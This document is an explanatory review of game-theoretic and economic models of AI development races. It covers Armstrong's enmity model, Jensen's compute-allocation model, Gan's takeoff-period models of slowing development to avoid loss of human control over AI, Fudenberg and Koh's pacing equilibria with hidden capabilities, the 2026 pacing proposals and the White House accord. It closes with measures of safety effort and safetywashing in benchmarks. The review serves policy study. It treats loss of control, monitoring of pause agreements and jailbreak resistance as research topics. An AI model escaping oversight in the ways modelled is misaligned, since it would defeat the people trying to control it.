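A team that wins and avoids disaster gets a payoff of 1, and in a disaster every team gets 0. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 minus its enmity, a measure of how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

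If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety in equilibrium is

safety of the winner = lead / enmity,

up to a maximum of 1, where the lead is the difference in capability between the top two teams. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader then chooses a safety of 0.4. The second team can expect 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from losing. To win, it would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, which would give it a payoff below 0.2, so it doesn't try. If the leader chose any more safety, the second team could overtake it. With a lead of only 0.05, the leader's safety would fall to 0.1 and the chance of disaster would rise from 60 to 90 percent.

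Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that winning depends mostly on ability. When μ is close to 0, winning depends almost entirely on taking risks, and the teams take no precautions at all. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
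|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. They were surprised that more knowledge of capabilities usually raises it. If each team knows just its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. If teams know everyone's capability, even a strong leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind.

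Adding teams also usually makes the race more dangerous. Gan cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues with a similar result, in which splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With a μ of 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals.

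### Luck, shared prizes and human players

The team with the highest score always wins in this race, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the odds of winning depend on the lead:

odds of winning = e^(m × lead in score).

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. If m is 6, a competitor with a lead of 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time, and if m is 60, more than 99 percent of the time. Races are generally safer when m is low, because giving up safety then improves the chance of winning less.

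Luck also affects whether sharing information about capabilities makes a race more dangerous. It does so only when m is high, meaning that small leads decide the race. When m is low, the race is safer if competitors know everyone's capability than if each knows only its own. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the change comes at an m of about 6. They illustrate their results with cases such as the space race, but nobody has measured m for AI.

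Sharing the prize is one way to reduce the pressure. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) model a race in which every firm promises to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes if it wins. Losing then hurts a firm less, which has the same effect on safety as lower enmity. Suppose enmity is 1, the winner gives away half of its profits, and firms consider a donation 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity falls to 0.5 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.4), or 0.625, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 raises its safety from 0.2 to 0.32. The firms have to trust the winner to pay, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

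There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps, but unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The researchers expected more caution at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but found no significant difference.

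In further exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The experiment gives some support to the idea that rivals lead each other to take more risks. It doesn't test the central problem in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, because a player's unsafe choices put only that player at risk of a setback.

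### Two production functions

Jensen and colleagues replace fixed capability with performance that developers produce from compute. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance (X) and safety (Z):

performance = b × X^g

odds of safety = a × Z^h / performance^τ

Odds of 9 mean 9 to 1, or a 90 percent chance that the developer doesn't cause a disaster. The equations have five parameters:

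- **g** is the elasticity of performance to the compute spent on it.
- **h** is the elasticity of the odds of safety to the compute spent on safety.
- **τ** is the percentage by which the odds of safety fall when performance rises by 1 percent. A high τ means that more capable systems are much harder to make safe.
- **a** and **b** are the developer's productivity at safety and performance.

The paper uses β, α and θ for g, h and τ. It also allows τ to be negative, which would mean that better performance makes a system safer.

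A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize if nobody causes a disaster, and every developer suffers a fixed loss if somebody does. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, including one that loses the race, while in the other version only the winner can.

In an invented example, two identical developers compete for a prize of $100 billion, and a disaster would cost each of them $50 billion. Here g and h are 0.5, τ is 1.5, and a is set so that each developer has a 90 percent chance of being safe in equilibrium. Each developer then spends about $4 billion on performance and $4 billion on safety. The chance that neither causes a disaster is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, and each developer's expected payoff is about $23 billion.

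Both developers would be better off if they agreed to halve their spending on performance. Each would still have an even chance of winning, but the chance of avoiding disaster would rise to 88 percent and each developer's expected payoff to $32 billion. If only one then returned to its old spending, it would win 59 percent of the time and its expected payoff would rise to $34 billion, while its rival's would fall to $21 billion. Without enforcement, each developer would therefore have an incentive to break the agreement.

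### When cheaper compute makes AI less safe

Cheaper compute lets developers buy more of both performance and safety. In the example, if a developer quadruples its compute for each, performance doubles. The extra safety compute doubles the odds of safety, but the higher performance divides them by 2^1.5, or about 2.8, for a net fall of 29 percent. Developers respond by shifting some spending towards safety, which makes up for part of the loss.

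The table shows the chance of disaster in equilibrium after the price of compute falls by three quarters. To make the rows comparable, a is set so that the chance is 19 percent before the price falls.

| τ | Chance of disaster before | Chance of disaster after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% | 15% |
| 1 | 19% | 19% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 21% |

For identical developers, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if τ is greater than h/g, and less likely if τ is smaller. The paper's introduction reverses this condition, but the equations and the formal claim support the version given here. A tax on compute would therefore improve safety only if performance grows fast enough, and makes safety hard enough, to outweigh the extra compute that lower prices would make available for safety work.

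### Whom to subsidise

A government or cloud provider could also make compute cheaper for one developer. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can bring the chance of a disaster as close to zero as desired. Its rivals can hardly compete, so it can win easily and spend its cheap compute on safety. A smaller subsidy may make a disaster more likely, because it improves the developer's performance while its rivals keep competing. The finding about large subsidies also assumes that the prize is fixed. A developer that valued more powerful AI for its own sake might keep putting compute into performance even without rivals.

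If one developer is more productive than the other and τ is high, helping the laggard tends to raise the risk. The laggard already has a strong incentive to neglect safety, and as it catches up, the leader has to neglect safety too. Helping the leader widens the gap and lets it spend more on safety. In the paper's example, the leader is twice as productive and the subsidy halves the price of compute. Subsidising only the leader is safest when τ is moderately high, but giving no subsidy is safer when τ is very high.

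When τ is low, whether it is better to help the leader or the laggard depends on who can cause a disaster. If either developer can, helping the laggard is better, because a wider gap would push the laggard to neglect safety. If only the winner can, helping the leader is better for any τ above −1.

Other models give conflicting results on whether helping laggards catch up adds risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models races between states, a laggard whose rival is only moderately hostile uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader, so closing the gap adds a risk. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a related model by Stafford and colleagues in which a wider gap raises the risk between bitter enemies. The case against helping laggards therefore depends on how hostile the rivals are, as well as on τ.

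Subsidising the more careful developer is not always safer. Jensen and colleagues consider developers who disagree about the productivity of safety work (a). If only the winner can cause a disaster and one developer thinks safety is far easier than the other does, it is better to subsidise the developer that thinks safety is harder. If the disagreement is smaller, that subsidy can backfire. Subsidising the careful developer can also backfire when that developer expects greater losses from a disaster than its rival does. The less careful developer may respond by cutting safety further, whereas the careful one would have kept more of its safety spending if its rival had been subsidised instead.

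Jensen and colleagues estimated none of these parameters from data, but they cited a finding by Bai and colleagues that helpful language models and harmless ones improve at similar rates as they get larger. If this carried over to compute, g and h would be about equal and the threshold for τ would be about 1, but we would still need to estimate τ. That would require measuring how much harder safety becomes as models improve, and how much safety work reduces performance, which a later section covers.

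Jensen and colleagues also did not prove their results mathematically, because the equations have no simple solution. They solved the equations by computer for many combinations of parameters and accepted a claim if it held in all of them. Each developer in the model chooses its spending only once, so safety research can't build up over time as it does in later models such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

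### When customers pay for safety

Customers may also pay for safety. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they performed well but were unsafe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) develops this idea for a company that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses.

One of Tsoy's examples is a group of travel agencies that use the model as a chatbot. If it gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses its reputation or pays a fine. The agency can reduce the number of accidents by collecting data for safety training, or pay the provider to do so. Its cost per unit sold is

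cost = base cost + penalty / (safety data)^j,

where j determines how quickly accidents become rarer as safety data grows. If j is 1, the best amount of safety data grows with the square root of the penalty. An agency that faces fines four times as large then collects twice as much data, which halves its accident rate. An agency with four times the sales also collects twice as much, because the same data protects more bookings.

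Competition can increase safety in this model. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs and wins customers from its rivals, so businesses invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profits. But competition also reduces each business's profits, and each one invests less in safety when there are more competitors.

The provider has a weaker incentive to do safety work because it has to bargain over fees and receives only part of the benefit, even though its work helps all its customers at once. In one example, customers pay a fixed subscription and do some safety training themselves, the provider gets half of the gain from each deal, and its data is only partly relevant to customers' tasks (a transfer exponent of 0.5). The provider then collects a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The customers make up the shortfall, but each has to pay for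 work that the provider could have done once for everyone.

Making the provider liable for accidents doesn't necessarily improve safety. If a regulator only moves existing liability from the businesses to the provider, the provider raises its fees and safety stays the same. Additional liability improves safety if developers can prevent most of the accidents. If they can't, it mainly reduces profits and can lead them to invest less.

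Minimum safety standards never reduce safety in Tsoy's model, although strict ones could drive the provider out of the market. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds that a weak standard can reduce safety in a market with one provider and one specialist business. Tsoy attributes the difference to the second model having simpler costs and no explicit bargaining or competition between businesses. The effect of a weak standard therefore depends on how the provider and its customers share costs, which varies between markets.

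### Which model fits which risk

Tsoy's model applies to accidents that happen often enough for customers to notice and that cost them money. It leaves out catastrophic risks, and it assumes that access to AI doesn't let one business drive the others out of the market. It also assumes that more safety data never makes the language model less useful, so it has no tradeoff like the one τ measures.

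*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that customers often can't tell which models are safe, so they may choose on features and performance instead. It contrasts AI with pharmaceuticals, where companies also compete to be first but regulators require extensive testing before a drug goes on sale. Even well-informed customers would have little reason to pay to prevent harm that falls mostly on other people, such as a cyberattack on a third party.

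The race models fit such harms better if coming first brings a large reward. In these models, a disaster hurts everyone, so a developer that spends money on safety gets only part of the benefit, and customers don't pay it for the benefit to others.

Businesses that use a laboratory's models may pay for fewer false or offensive answers, while competition with other laboratories discourages it from spending to prevent rare catastrophes. Higher total spending on safety would then be poor evidence that catastrophic risk is falling, because most of the money could be going to problems that customers can see.

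## Safety as knowledge that accumulates: models of slower development

In the race models above, developers choose their safety spending only once. Gan instead treats safety as a stock of knowledge (S) that builds up over time and protects every later model. Slower development then means that safety researchers know more by the time AI reaches each level of capability, but also that dangerous models stay in use for longer.

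The model covers what the AI Futures Project calls the takeoff period, which starts with the Automated Coder and ends with an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Capability (C) is an index from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of human control over AI.

### The three equations

A laboratory's total compute (Q) doubles every six months. At full speed, the laboratory uses 50 percent of it for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. Capability then advances at

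pace of C = φ(C) × √(x × Q),

where x is the share of compute that goes to capability research. Because of the square root, four times as much compute only doubles the pace. The productivity of research, φ(C), rises tenfold over the takeoff period because better models speed up the work.

Safety knowledge grows every month by

gain in S = 0.086 × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 0.05)),

where s is the share of compute that goes to safety research. At the usual 5 percent, the part in brackets equals 1. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, since a laboratory also learns from studying the models it has already released.

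Capability and safety knowledge together determine the hazard, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe:

hazard = (state(C) + step(C) × pace of C) × e^(−S).

State hazard comes from running a model at its current level of capability, so it adds up with every month of use. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model that nobody understands yet, so it adds up with every gain in capability. The distinction goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A slower laboratory takes the same steps but spends more months exposed to state hazard. Safety knowledge reduces both hazards by the same proportion.

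A year of safety research at the usual share adds 12 × 0.086, or 1.03, to S. This multiplies every later hazard by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36.

Slowing down by a year takes a surprisingly large cut in research. Suppose a laboratory halves its research share from 50 to 25 percent, which lowers its pace at any given date and capability by 29 percent. With constant compute, the 18-month takeoff would then last 25.5 months. But because compute keeps growing, research capacity doubles every 12 months, and the slower laboratory does its later work with more chips. The arrival date follows from

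2^(months/12) = 1 + (2^(18/12) − 1) × √2 = 3.59,

which gives 22.1 months, a delay of only 4.1. In that extra time, safety researchers learn enough to cut the hazard of the final model by another 30 percent. Over the whole takeoff period, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 66 percent.

### Why three laboratories race

Gan then models three competing laboratories. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three stand to gain, and a laboratory that finishes earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize. Finishing a month sooner raises a laboratory's expected payoff by 2.75 percent, of which 0.25 percentage points come from getting paid sooner and 2.5 from the better odds.

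A laboratory that slows down alone removes only a third of the hazard that would disappear if all three slowed equally. It therefore accepts a month's delay only if the same delay by everyone would cut cumulative hazard by at least 3 × 0.0275, or about 0.083. (Cumulative hazard is the monthly hazard added up over the takeoff period, and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to 1.39.)

If one rule binds all three laboratories, slowing down doesn't change anyone's odds of winning the prize. Only the 0.25 percent still counts against delay, so a month is worth waiting if it cuts cumulative hazard by 0.0025. Gan calculates the common research share that would maximise the laboratories' combined payoff:

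| Case | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule cuts the research share by a factor of more than 800, but it makes the takeoff period less than four times as long, again because compute keeps growing. The rule also does not account for what customers lose by waiting almost six years for better AI. The 47 percent in the third row is a better guide to what a politically plausible slowdown might achieve if laboratories did no extra safety research.

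Slowing down has much less effect when only one laboratory does it. If one of the three cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent.

Gan also considers an ideal form of open source, in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. No laboratory could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule without being forced to. In practice, laboratories release their work after a delay and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish, so the real effect could be very different.

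### More safety research at the same speed

Raising every laboratory's safety share from 5 to 25 percent speeds up learning by only 62 percent, because 0.5 + 0.5 × √5 is 1.62. If the laboratories kept their research share at 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 46 percent. But safer development gives them less reason to hold back. In the race, they raise their research share to 75 percent, all the compute left after safety, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6 percent.

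With the same 25 percent safety share, the common rule lowers the chance to 4.1 percent. Almost all of that reduction comes from the extra time, since the common rule lowers the chance to 5.8 percent even with the usual safety share. At that share, safety knowledge cuts the hazard to 21 percent of its unprotected level after 18 months and to 0.3 percent after 69 months.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan compares taking extra compute for safety from customers with taking it from capability research. In the main example, customers give up about two months of services at the takeoff period's average level. If the laboratory spends that compute on safety, mostly early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent with no delay to capability.

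Taking compute from capability research also gives safety researchers more time, but it delays when the laboratory finishes and can turn its research chips over to customers. Whether this sacrifices less than taking compute from customers during the takeoff period depends on how many of those chips customers could use. The two options break even at a customer share of 63.5 percent after the takeoff period. Above that share, taking compute from customers during the takeoff period sacrifices less.

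### What the numbers rest on

The 75 percent figure is a judgement, which Gan took from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals for pacing American AI companies. He also reports results for a 25 percent chance at full speed, which the common rule lowers to 3.8 percent. He notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent for comparable outcomes.

The value of time is also largely an assumption. The AI Futures Project judged that if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats this regime as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, and calculates how fast safety knowledge would have to grow to produce the same result, which gives the 0.086. Gan fitted the model to a judgement that a year of delay makes AI much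 safer, so the model can't be evidence for that claim.

He also chose the strength of the commercial prize so that racing laboratories would put 50 percent of their compute into research, so the 18 months is an input to the model, while the 69 months is a result. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, the contest for the prize can't explain a research share of 50 percent, because the laboratories would put more than that into research even without the contest.

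Safety learning in the model depends mostly on how much time passes. Compute grows 8-fold during an 18-month takeoff, but spending 5 percent of it on safety yields the same amount of knowledge in the last month as in the first. A laboratory that did no dedicated safety research would still learn half as fast as usual, and one that used all its compute for safety would learn only 2.7 times as fast as usual. These assumptions make it hard to substitute compute for time, which strengthens the case for slowing down.

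Slowing development can increase the risk of catastrophe if safety research produces nothing. In Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), cutting the research share to 7.7 percent under this condition raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends more months with dangerous models and learns nothing from the delay.

A 12-month pause at the start would still lower the chance by 4.7 points, even though the first models are not very dangerous and the laboratory would have more compute when it resumed, so it would pass through the dangerous levels faster. This benefit depends on step hazard rising only in proportion to speed. If rapid jumps in capability are disproportionately dangerous, the compute that builds up during a pause could make the pause harmful.

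The main calculations also assume that the danger ends once AI surpasses top human experts, perhaps because an AI still under control can help make its successors safe. If the danger continues past that point, delays late in the takeoff period become more valuable, because the safety knowledge gained during them also reduces the later risk.

### If safety research needs stronger models

Researchers may not be able to learn much about controlling advanced AI from today's systems. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that current models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If safety research keeps getting more productive as models improve, it might be better to develop AI further before pausing.

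Gan tests this with a 12-month pause in which the laboratory moves its capability research compute to safety. He varies how much more productive safety research becomes by the end of the takeoff period and how much early knowledge still applies to the final models:

| Productivity of safety research at the end | Early knowledge that still applies | Best month to pause | Risk after an immediate pause | Risk after the best-timed pause |
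|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | 100% | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 times as high | 100% | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | 50% | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| 3 times as high | 50% | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Higher research productivity alone doesn't justify delaying the pause. With the additional compute, an immediate pause already removes about 89 percent of the later hazard, so better research can't reduce it much further. Delaying the pause helps only when early knowledge also loses much of its value, and even then the gain is 3 points. That loss of value has a larger effect than the timing, since the remaining risk doubles when half of the early knowledge stops being useful, whether the pause is immediate or delayed.

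A threefold rise in productivity is a fairly mild version of the objection. If researchers could learn nothing from early models, an early pause would produce no safety knowledge. We would need to know how well results from weaker models carry over to stronger ones, which Gan assumes instead of measuring.

### Safety that advances at a fixed speed

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh instead model safety as a threshold that rises at a fixed speed, whatever the firms do. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete stop to full speed. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When it is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard that may grow with the gap. All of this hazard is state hazard, so a firm that pauses above the threshold remains in danger until the threshold catches up.

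Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. Suppose one period of development at full speed raises the logarithm of a firm's own profit by 2 and lowers its rival's by 1. Suppose also that safety advances at half that speed and the hazard is constant above the threshold.

Each firm's log profits grow by 2 − 1 = 1 per period if both race, and by half that if both keep pace with safety. Racing therefore adds 0.5 to growth, so if the hazard is below 0.5, both firms earn more by racing even after allowing for the chance of disaster.

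A firm facing a rival that always races has more to lose by slowing down. It gives up half of its own growth, which costs it 0.5 × 2 = 1 per period, and the rival keeps advancing. It will slow down only if the hazard is above 1. In general, the two cutoffs are

lower cutoff = (1 − safety's speed) × (own gain − rival's loss)

upper cutoff = (1 − safety's speed) × own gain.

They divide the possibilities into three regions:

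| Hazard in the example | Which strategies are equilibria | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing | Both firms earn more by racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing | Both prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to |
| Above 1 | Only pacing | Slowing down pays even against a rival that races |

If the hazard varies with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally profitable.

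Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If safety advanced at 90 percent of full speed, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

"Low" hazard here means low compared with the profits from racing. Firms that race forever move ever further above the threshold, so a disaster eventually happens even in the first region. The firms count only their own lost profits, so a society that also counted the harm to everyone else could want pacing at a much lower hazard.

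The pacing equilibrium also doesn't guarantee a slowdown from every starting point. If safety is already far behind capabilities, the leading firm keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and leave the firm exposed to danger meanwhile. Agreements to pace may therefore be easier to sustain before capabilities are far ahead of safety.

### Hidden capabilities

Firms can develop models internally long before they release them. In an extension of their model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival sees a new AI model only after a fixed lag. A firm that breaks an understanding to pace development can then race unnoticed during the lag and keep the lead it gains.

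Firms can't sustain pacing in the lowest region, however short the lag, but can always sustain it in the highest. In between, firms gain by cheating if the lag exceeds a limit. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 per period and a hazard of 0.9, the limit is about 0.6 periods. With a hazard of 0.6, it falls to about 0.09. The length of a period is arbitrary, but the comparison shows that firms need much better information about each other when they see less danger.

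Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the laboratories could shorten the lag. This would help only if rivals learned what the evaluators found, or at least learned quickly that a firm had sped up.

Gan's racing laboratories, by contrast, would break any voluntary pledge to slow down. Gan's model differs from Fudenberg and Koh's mainly in what firms can do after someone cheats. Each of Gan's laboratories picks one research share for the entire takeoff period, so it can't respond to a rival that breaks its pledge. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can start racing again, and that threat can sustain an agreement. Real laboratories can respond too, but they see each other's progress imperfectly and there are more than two of them.

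### The 2026 proposals for pacing

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace AI development. Amodei called for pacing in September, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies from competition.

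Amodei thought that slower capability gains could give safety work an extra year or two. In Gan's model, the benefit depends heavily on how laboratories use the time. If a shared limit on research spreads a one-year delay over the takeoff period and safety keeps its 5 percent share, the chance of catastrophe falls to 47 percent. If laboratories instead stop capability research for the first year and give its compute to safety, the chance falls to 15 percent.

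The AI Futures Project listed four ways to pace laboratories. Gan adjusted each one to use about a year of delay and tested it under ten sets of assumptions about safety research:

| Proposal | The AI Futures Project's example | Change in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | Falls by 15 to 71 points |
| Temporary pause | All compute serves customers (Gan's version in this test moves research compute to safety) | Falls by 21 to 68 points |
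| Older models for AI research | Nine months behind the best model | Between a 36-point fall and a 12-point rise |
| Cap on monthly risk | 1% per company | Between a 74-point fall and a 24-point rise |

The last two mostly slow development late in the takeoff period, when models in use are already dangerous and there is less future hazard for new knowledge to reduce. The cap on risk also requires assessors to measure the monthly chance of catastrophe. Gan assumes they can, but nobody yet knows how.

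A regulator might want to promise both a cap on risk and a limit on delay. Without safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times the cap. Laboratories would need to halve that hazard 5.8 times, which takes at least 17.2 months if they use all their compute for safety. A 12-month limit on delay gives them 30 months in total, which seems to be enough, but no plan can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes.

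He also constructs a plan that works if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed level. Laboratories spend a year entirely on safety, then repeat the original 18 months of development. They now have four times as much compute, so an eighth of it is enough to match the old pace and the rest can go to safety. At 69 percent productivity, the plan lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8 percent. Customers would get nothing for 30 months, so the plan is useful mainly as a test of what is possible. If half of the early knowledge doesn't carry over to later models, the plan fails even at the assumed productivity.

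### Pausing with a foreign rival

A slowdown in one country could let another catch up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a follower that is six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because there would be less and less left to copy. The leader could therefore pause for more than six months and stay ahead, but not indefinitely.

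If both countries agree to pause, each must be able to detect and respond to a secret restart by the other. This gets harder over time because both keep adding chips. In Gan's example, a follower that secretly restarted at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, but one that restarted after two years would need only 5.7 months. Deterring a restart therefore takes more monitoring as the pause goes on, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs at least one side more than the agreement is worth to it. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months. Verified safety research by both countries extends it to 25.5 months at the original monitoring cost.

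Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart it in 2040. That five-year pause is well beyond any of the limits above. Those limits depend on invented payoffs and monitoring costs, so they don't show that Plan A would fail. But they suggest that such an agreement would need to limit the growth of compute as well as its use, or have very cheap and fast monitoring.

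### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the US president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies committed to internal safety controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

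Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from finishing early. The audits could reduce risk by prompting companies to do more safety research, but in his model the chance of catastrophe is still 53.6 percent even with a safety share of 25 percent. The audits could also make safety research more productive. If the laboratories kept the same pace, a 25 percent improvement in productivity would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent, but they would speed up, so the chance would fall only to 66 percent.

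Gan's model leaves out whether the audits themselves would work. These figures also depend on laboratories being free to speed up when safety improves, which a laboratory already limited by its supply of chips or researchers might not be able to do.

Under Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions, audits could also help by revealing hidden capabilities early enough for rivals to respond. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, and it doesn't set a pace of development that auditors could check companies against. The signatories will meet regularly to agree on safety standards and could set a pace then. An agreement among competitors to slow down would raise questions under competition law, although Gan argues that regulators should distinguish limits on research speed from agreements on prices or output.

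## What safety effort has been measured to produce

The models of slower development use an assumed rate at which research makes AI safer. To estimate that rate from data, we would need to know how much effort goes into safety, what it produces, and how much more a larger effort would produce. Researchers have rough figures for the effort and a few measurements of narrow results, but no estimate of how much a unit of effort lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

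### Papers, staff and compute

ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks research on new technologies, counted about 45,000 articles related to AI safety published between 2018 and 2023. These made up about 2 percent of all AI research, according to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*. The yearly number roughly quadrupled over the period, but AI research as a whole grew too.

The 2 percent figure depends on a very broad definition. No journal or database category identifies the field's articles, so ETO wrote its own definition and trained a classifier to find articles that fit it. The count leaves out articles published only in Chinese and research that companies keep private.

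The business intelligence firm Glass.ai estimated the number of safety staff by searching LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3 percent of their more than 11,000 employees, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimate too low but didn't give their own figures, and xAI didn't respond. Anthropic, for which Glass.ai found 119 people, replied that safety is part of the work of all its key teams.

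Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that safety work used about 6 percent of the company's research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research used about 12 percent. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* instead says that 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources go to safety monitoring, which seems to combine the two figures.

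The 6 percent covers one week at one company, Anthropic, and excludes the compute that serves customers. Gan's laboratories start with 5 percent of all their compute on safety and 50 percent on capability research, so safety gets about 9 percent of their research compute, compared with 6 percent at Anthropic.

Companies could make such figures comparable by logging every job they run. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a database that records each job's chip-hours and details such as its user, model and data, so that an auditor could check how the company divides its compute. They think a company under pressure could cheat a basic version, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error could be as large as a company's entire safety budget, and the system would be better suited to checking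 a limit on capability research than a small minimum for safety.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to its new Superalignment team, which was to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. Unnamed sources quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said the team never received it. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and the company disbanded the team in May 2024 after both its leaders resigned, as Quartz reported. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's actual share at 1 to 2 percent, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

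The promise was also vague. One source said OpenAI never settled whether the team would get 20 percent each year for four years or 5 percent a year. The baseline also matters, because a fixed amount of compute becomes a smaller share as a company's total grows. If OpenAI's compute grew 2.4-fold a year, 20 percent of its original compute would be about 8 percent of the total after one year and 3.5 percent after two.

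### Safety scores that rise with capability

Even with good figures for effort, researchers would need a measure of safety that doesn't simply rise with capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues tested whether existing safety benchmarks met this condition. They combined dozens of models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, then calculated how that score correlated with each safety benchmark. A correlation near 1 means that more capable models almost always look safer, and one near 0 means that capability barely predicts the safety result.

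Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with both capability and training compute. One was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could therefore train a larger model with no new safety work and present the higher score as safety progress, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) correlated much less with capability. More capable models did worse on a test that rates models as safer if they know less about making weapons.

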